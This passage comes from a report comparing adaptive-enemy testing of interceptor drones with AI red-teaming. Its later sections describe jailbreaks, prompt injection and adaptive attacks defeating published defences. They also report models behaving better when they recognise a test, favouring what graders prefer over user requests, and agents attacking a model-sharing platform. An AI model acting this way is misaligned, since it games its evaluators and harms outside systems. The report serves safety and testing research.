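| 5 | Success | 1.82 |
| 6 | Failure | 2.74 |
| 7 | Failure | 3.66 |
| 8 | Success | 3.19 |
| 9 | Failure | 4.11 (alarm) |

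While the interceptor still succeeds 80% of the time, the total tends to fall back to zero. If the success rate drops to 50%, the total rises by an average of 0.22 per mission (0.5 × 0.92 − 0.5 × 0.47), so it would take about 18 missions to reach 4. The average is about 16 after accounting for the fact that the total cannot go below zero.

A lower alarm level shortens detection time but causes more false alarms. With the level at 4, an interceptor that still works normally would set off a false alarm about once in 400 missions. Lowering the level to 3 would cut the average detection time from 16 missions to 12, but raise the false alarm rate to about one in 160 missions.

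Large drops are easier to detect. If success fell to 30%, the alarm would come after about eight missions. Detecting a fall to 65% would take about 40, because the total would barely rise on average. These figures assume independent missions, which is doubtful when ten attackers arrive together on a foggy night. Analysts could count such a raid as a few missions instead of ten.

### Repair time and the enemy's cycle

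An interceptor that flies three missions a day completes eighteen in six days, but one that flies three a week takes six weeks. At the slower rate, the enemy could have its next countermeasure ready by the time the alarm sounds.

Suppose each repair restores the success rate to 80%, the enemy needs 42 days to find a new countermeasure, and success then stays at 50% until the next repair. The average success rate depends on the total time to detect and repair:

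| Missions | Days to detect | Days to repair, retest and release | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a day | 6 | 7 | 73% |
| 3 a day | 6 | 26 | 67% |
| 3 a week | 42 | 26 | 61% |
| 3 a day | 6 | 180 | 56% |

A repair that takes longer than the enemy's cycle still helps in this model, but the benefit shrinks as the delay grows. The real benefit of a slow repair may be smaller, because the model assumes that the enemy waits for each repair before developing anything new. An enemy who keeps working could add a second countermeasure before the developers have dealt with the first.

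The table also shows that a base with three missions a week gains little from shortening a 26-day repair by a few days, since most of the delay comes from detection. The base could speed up detection by combining its results with those of other bases, or by having a red team attack regularly to provide more missions. DK Unity, a drone maker that took part in a NATO exercise in Latvia, told The Canadian Press that it receives weekly feedback through a Ukrainian partner working with more than 100 combat units.

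The same Latvian adviser warned NATO countries against buying large numbers of Ukraine's best drones and keeping them for a future war. Stored weapons produce no combat data, so testers would have to rely on intelligence about new countermeasures and trials with a red team instead.

### Missing data and unclear causes

Combat provides poor data because many weapons are destroyed whether they succeed or fail, so nobody recovers their logs. Missing results are especially harmful if failures are more likely than successes to go unrecorded. If the base records every success but only half of the failures, an interceptor that succeeds 50% of the time will appear to succeed 67% of the time. The cumulative sum test would then need more than 60 missions to raise the alarm, instead of about 16.

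Drones can transmit data before impact, and a second drone can watch the result, but jamming may block both drones' signals. Analysts should therefore keep a separate count of missions that return no report. If that count suddenly rises, something has changed, even if the cause is not yet known.

Soldiers may also stop using a weapon before there are enough results to judge it. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that when troops receive a weapon that fails, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside", according to The Washington Post. A test that needs 18 missions can't be completed with three, so a sharp fall in use should itself prompt an investigation.

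Even complete data may not reveal why a weapon fails. Ukraine's guided shells from other Western countries also became less accurate, including some that did not rely on satellite navigation, and the reason was unclear. A new crew, a bad batch of batteries or a change in the weather could lower the interceptor's success rate just as a new enemy tactic could.

Developers can narrow down the cause by randomly assigning the old and new software to different nights, or by reproducing the suspected tactic on a test range. A commander can act on an alarm before the cause is certain, by moving the failing weapon to a less important task while engineers investigate.

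### Exploits that an enemy saves

An enemy that finds a serious weakness might not use it at once. It could keep sending ordinary attackers, let the base rely more heavily on the interceptor, and exploit the weakness on the night of a major offensive. The weakness would not show in mission data before then, because the success rate would stay at 80%. If every interceptor then failed, the alarm would sound after five missions, but a repair would arrive long after the offensive had begun.

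The JDAM and Excalibur cases suggest that Russia often used its countermeasures promptly. They are weak evidence about whether Russia has saved other exploits, though, because a countermeasure it has never used would not appear in any Ukrainian assessment.

An enemy that saves an exploit gives up its benefit in the meantime, cannot fully test it in combat without revealing it, and may lose it if an unrelated software update removes the weakness. Frequent updates shorten an exploit's likely life, but they do not remove the danger. The main defence is to have red teams attack the fielded version to find weaknesses the enemy has not yet used. A base can also keep guns or another type of interceptor, so that one weakness cannot defeat its whole defence.

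### Faults in fast updates

A hurried repair can do more harm than the problem it was meant to fix. Like the repaired Go program, an updated interceptor might handle the new tactic but do worse against ordinary attacks. If thousands of interceptors receive the same faulty update overnight, they may all fail in the same way.

Releasing the update to a few units first catches common faults. If a fault causes a failure in 10% of missions, there is an 88% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 missions (1 − 0.9²⁰). For a fault that appears in 1% of missions, the chance is only 18%, so developers should also keep the previous version ready for units to return to quickly.

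Some tests are too important to shorten. A new decoy filter may reasonably go to a few units after two days of trials, but a change that affects how the interceptor recognises friendly aircraft needs the full set of safety tests, even if they take longer than the enemy takes to adapt. Keeping these two functions in separate parts of the software makes it easier to test them on different schedules, provided that testers check that a change to one cannot affect the other.

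### Who bears the cost of learning

Learning from combat means that some attacks get through before anyone knows there is a problem. If success falls from 80% to 50%, about five more attackers than usual reach the base in the 18 missions before the alarm (0.3 × 18). If the repair takes another 26 days at three missions a day, the total rises to about 29 additional attackers. The people under attack did not agree to take part in an experiment, and civilians may have had no say in whether the military used the weapon.

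Supporters of continuous evaluation can reply that the enemy will adapt whether or not anyone keeps records, and that ignoring the results would let more attackers through. This is a good argument for collecting data, but it does not justify fielding a poorly tested weapon and relying on combat to reveal its faults. Developers could have found many of those faults with a red team, at no risk to civilians.

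The cumulative sum test is also unsuitable for the most serious failures. If a weapon attacks a civilian vehicle, the military should suspend or restrict its use after that first case instead of adding 0.92 to a total and waiting for more failures.

### Giving test results an expiry date

Conventional testing assumes that results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system. Richard and colleagues call this assumption "evidence currency" and argue that it fails for AI agents whose memory changes their behaviour while the software version stays the same. An enemy that learns weakens the assumption even for a weapon that never changes. Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field a system becomes a continuing one, and this applies to both cases.

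Test results could expire quickly. If the enemy were equally likely to find a working countermeasure on any day, and took six weeks on average, a test result would have a 37% chance of still holding after six weeks and about a 1% chance after six months. Real weapons will vary widely around this rough estimate, as the GBU-39 and Excalibur did.

A programme could therefore set an expiry date for each test result and withdraw the result sooner after certain events, such as an alarm from the mission data, a new type of enemy jammer, or the capture of an intact weapon. Results about flight in rain could stay valid for years, while results about decoys might last for a month or two.

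When a test result expires, a named official could decide to keep using the weapon while a new test takes place, perhaps with a human approving each attack. Similarly, when a threat exceeds what a programme planned for, the Defense Science Board recommends that the department formally assess the risk, then either accept it or plan an upgrade.

### Task Force Easy and the planned drone command

The Pentagon has begun to organise for faster adaptation. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new team that works on small drones and ground robots, starting with one-way attack drones that a pilot flies by video link. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, said that the US military adapts new technology more slowly than its enemies, and that the aim is "adaptation dominance" as well as large numbers of drones. The team will also develop tactics and standards, and help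 the combat training centres evaluate new equipment. Those evaluations could test the team's drones against dedicated opposing forces that change their methods, if the centres allow it.

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a larger reorganisation that would create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its approved mission includes a commitment to "operationalize adaptation". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to nominate a commander by 7 January and reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise the command.

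The milestones in Vincent's account concern careers, legal authorities and the choice of commander, not testing or mission data. Buying new drones quickly is only part of adaptation. To find out whether it is improving, the command would need to record the time between each weapon's first unexplained failures and a tested repair, and how well the weapon performs in the meantime.

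## What weapons testing shares with AI safety red-teaming

Companies that develop AI models also have people try to make them fail, a practice called red-teaming, after the military term. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. Their working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer.

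Most of this testing concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending email or running code. Red teams mainly look for two kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer has prohibited. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads while working for the user. A prompt injection resembles a decoy because in both cases the attacker controls part of what the system perceives.

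### Who attacks AI models in 2026

AI companies have their own red teams and invite outsiders to test their models. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside groups that assessed GPT-5 for deception, laboratory planning and the ability to attack computer systems, among other risks. In early 2026, the nonprofit METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies also provided the models' unedited reasoning and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.

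Software now carries out many of the attacks in AI red-teaming. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of more than 50 computer environments, including email and payment services, and an AI agent that attacks other agents inside them. The project took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months and produced 3,876 attack tasks. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded against the most robust agent, and almost 60% of one type succeeded against the least robust. The researchers had first refined the attacks against a stand-in agent, so these figures measure resistance to strong attacks, not how often ordinary users encounter problems.

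*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a method that can train both an attacking model and a defending model by reinforcement learning. The attacker receives more reward the closer the defender comes to meeting a forbidden objective, and the defender receives the opposite. The defender also receives reward on harmless requests, because otherwise it could learn to refuse everything. Weapons testers can train similar adversaries in simulation.

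### How the adversaries differ

| | Language model or agent | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who the adversary is | Anyone with an account, including criminals and states | A military or an armed group |
| What it wants | Forbidden help, private data or control of someone else's agent | To get past the weapon, waste its ammunition or make it attack the wrong target |
| Number of attempts | Often thousands, at little cost | As many as its drones, crews and time allow |
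| Access | Can question the public version freely, and can study the inside of a model that is free to download | Sees the weapon in combat, and has a copy only if it steals or captures one |
| Speed of a fix | A company can change a filter on its own servers quickly, but retraining takes longer | Each change needs tests and delivery to units in the field |
| Cost of a failure | Ranges from an offensive answer to stolen data or help with a serious attack | Deaths, a lost base or an attack on civilians |

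The number of attempts an attacker can make affects how testers should read a failure rate. If a jailbreak works on a model once in 1,000 tries, someone who runs it 5,000 times has a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). If attacks on an interceptor drone succeeded equally rarely and each used up one enemy drone, the enemy would lose about 1,000 drones per success. The same rate could therefore be unacceptable for the model and excellent for the interceptor. The difference disappears if the enemy finds a weakness it can exploit nearly every time.

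AI models are not always faster to fix than weapons, because a company cannot repair copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A military controls its own weapons, although it may take months to update them all.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Both fields have found that a defence tested only on fixed attacks looks stronger than it is. The best-known evidence for language models is *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their developers had typically tested them on lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not tailored to the defence.

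The researchers tested the same defences with attackers that adapted to each one. Some attackers were programs that used feedback from earlier attempts, and others were people from an online contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. With the adaptive attackers, the rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. For one model that its developers had trained on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

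The same thing happened with the Go program KataGo, whose repaired versions beat old attackers but lost to newly trained ones. Go programs and language models have little in common, so the shared result suggests that the problem comes from testing with fixed attacks rather than from one type of software. An autonomous weapon that passed a test against a fixed list of decoys could still fail against new ones, though neither study tested a weapon.

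*The Attacker Moves Second* is a limited guide to how weak the defences are in practice. The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. In a selected set of cases, people succeeded every time and an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But the figure for people counts a success by anyone in the group, so it does not show that a typical participant did better than the automated search.

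In one case, keeping the defence secret reduced an automated attack's success rate only modestly, from 95% to 76%.

Some newer work reports results against fixed and adaptive attacks separately. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) presents a defence that stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and did only modestly worse against attackers that adapted. The paper also proves mathematically that, under this defence, text from an attacker cannot authorise an action, whatever the text contains. Adaptive attackers tried to break this guarantee 12 times and failed each time. The proof matters much more than these trials, because after 12 failures the true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

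A weapon could have a similar boundary outside its AI software. A simple mechanism might prevent the interceptor from firing beyond a fixed zone around the base, whatever its camera appears to show. This would limit the damage from a successful deception but wouldn't make deception harder. An enemy could still fool the camera inside the zone or attack the navigation system that tracks the interceptor's position.

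### A system that recognises the test

An ordinary missile flies the same way on a test range as in a war if the physical conditions are the same. A language model may detect from its input that it is being tested and behave differently. The system under test then distorts its own test results, which seldom happens in weapons testing.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The two organisations also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. Good scores may therefore partly reflect a model's skill at working out what the grader prefers.

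Test results can be misleading if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In a hypothetical example, a language model plans missions for armed drones, and testers measure how often it respects the limits on where the drones may attack. It does so 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 97.2% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90%). In combat, where it assumes the mission is real, the rate is 90%, so violations are more than three times as common as they would be at the measured rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the wrong figure.

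This problem is unlikely to matter for a weapon whose neural network only picks out drones in a camera image. Such a network may do worse in battle because the surroundings look different, but it has no evident way to reason about whether it is being tested. The problem could matter for weapons that use language models to interpret orders, plan missions or choose targets. Militaries are already bringing such models close to these decisions. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which Richard and colleagues describe as a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Agent Network is not itself a weapon, and there appears to be no public evidence that it behaves differently in tests.

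A test range contains many clues that a model is being tested, such as familiar coordinates, safety messages on the radio and the absence of civilians. Testers could remove these clues one at a time and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They could also have the model process data from real missions without giving it control of anything, and compare its choices with those it made on the range. A model might still detect that its choices have no effect, so neither check would prove that it behaves the same way in real use.

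### What weapons testers could borrow

Large-scale automated attack is the most obvious method the two fields could share, because a program can try far more variations than a human red team. Chen and colleagues decided whether an attack had worked by checking the final state of the simulated environment, for example whether an unauthorised payment had gone through. This is more reliable than having another language model judge the agent's account of what it did. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the false-positive rate of such judges by up to 90%. A weapons tester should likewise score an engagement by what the weapon hit, even if its software logs a plausible reason for the shot.

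Software companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Their main advantage is the number of independent people they attract. If each participant had a 1% chance of finding a certain weakness, a team of five would have about a 5% chance of finding it, but 500 people working separately would have a 99% chance. A military could hardly send an interceptor's software to 500 outsiders, but it could offer rewards to soldiers and engineers with security clearances who work elsewhere, and let them attack the weapon in a simulator. Paying only for previously unreported weaknesses would discourage participants from repeating one successful trick.

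The newest practice is to place outside evaluators inside a company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication.

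OpenAI followed a month later with a pilot for four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

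The argument for this arrangement is that an outsider who sees only the finished product misses much of what matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a platform for sharing AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model, and that tests of a finished model reveal less when the model can tell it is being tested. The argument about harm during development is weaker for weapons, since an unfinished drone has fewer opportunities to do harm than an AI agent connected to the internet, but the argument about company procedures applies fully. An evaluator at the interceptor's manufacturer could see which failures the developers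 had dismissed and which tests they had dropped.

Critics say OpenAI's version falls short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot does not meet the promise, but welcomes it because it was voluntary.

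Better access does not guarantee that the public can check the result. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this removal, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. Weapons evaluators could ask for the same right, since disclosing that evidence was removed would not reveal how to defeat the weapon.

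Embedded evaluators also cannot replace a held-out opponent, because after months with the interceptor's developers they would probably share some of the developers' assumptions.

### What AI companies could borrow

A good military test report states what the attackers knew, how long they worked and what budget they had, and AI companies could report the same details about their red-teaming. A hospital or bank choosing between two AI agents needs to know whether defeating each one takes an afternoon or a year, not just whether it is possible.

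AI companies could also learn from independent operational testing, in which the manufacturer does not choose the examiner or decide what the examiner may examine. AI companies select their evaluators and negotiate the scope of their work. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but this is Anthropic's own rule. The recent cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office show that legal status alone does not guarantee a test office enough staff or keep its results public.

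Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a middle way, based partly on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Developers would make specific safety claims, and evaluators would try to verify or disprove them and publish the results. Apollo Research, which does this work and has an interest in seeing it expand, warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the findings little weight.

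### The criticism that AI red-teaming is too narrow

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies adopted only part of military red-teaming. After intelligence failures in the early 2000s, the US military began to teach red-teaming as a way to challenge assumptions in its own plans. AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model and pay less attention to the product around it, the people who use it and the decisions that shaped it. Many test only in English, and few of their members have training in law, ethics or the cultures in which people will use the model.

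The paper proposes two levels of red-teaming. At the model level, technical teams would continue to look for weaknesses. At the system level, people from several professions would question the project at seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Both would be part of a wider security effort in which a defending team works with the red team, someone tracks each problem, and testers check that the fixes have not caused new ones. The researchers say red-teaming is only for show without this follow-up.

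System-level red-teaming of the interceptor would start before anyone wrote its software. The red team might ask whether the base needs an autonomous weapon at all, or whether nets and concrete shelters would protect it more cheaply. Later, it might ask what happens when operators trust the interceptor so much that they stop practising with their guns. Testing against a learned adversary cannot raise such questions, because the adversary is trained only to get past the weapon it faces.

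The proposal is based on argument and experience in computer security, not on an experiment in which broader red teams found more serious problems than narrow ones. It has some indirect support from research, cited by Richard and colleagues, in which the software framework connecting several agents affected their performance about as much as the choice of model did. Testing the model alone would therefore miss an important influence. But with a very broad remit, a team with 100 hours could spend them all in meetings and never attack anything.

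### Where the comparison fails

AI red teams can usually attack the same model that customers use, so an attack that succeeds in testing is likely to work in real use. An automated attacker of a weapon has to practise on a simulation, and some of its successes may depend on errors in the simulator. Thousands of automated attacks are therefore much stronger evidence about a chatbot than about an interceptor.

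Public AI models also face real attackers every day, mostly with limited consequences, and their developers can learn from the attempts. A new weapon may go years in peacetime without facing a real enemy, then face a very capable one within a week. A company can close the account of someone who keeps attacking its model, but a military has no such power over its enemy.

A language model can often refuse when it is unsure. An unnecessary refusal annoys the user but seldom does lasting harm, so developers can accept some false alarms in return for fewer successful attacks. If an interceptor holds its fire whenever something looks suspicious, attackers can defeat it just by looking suspicious. If it fires whenever it is unsure, it may shoot down a friendly aircraft.
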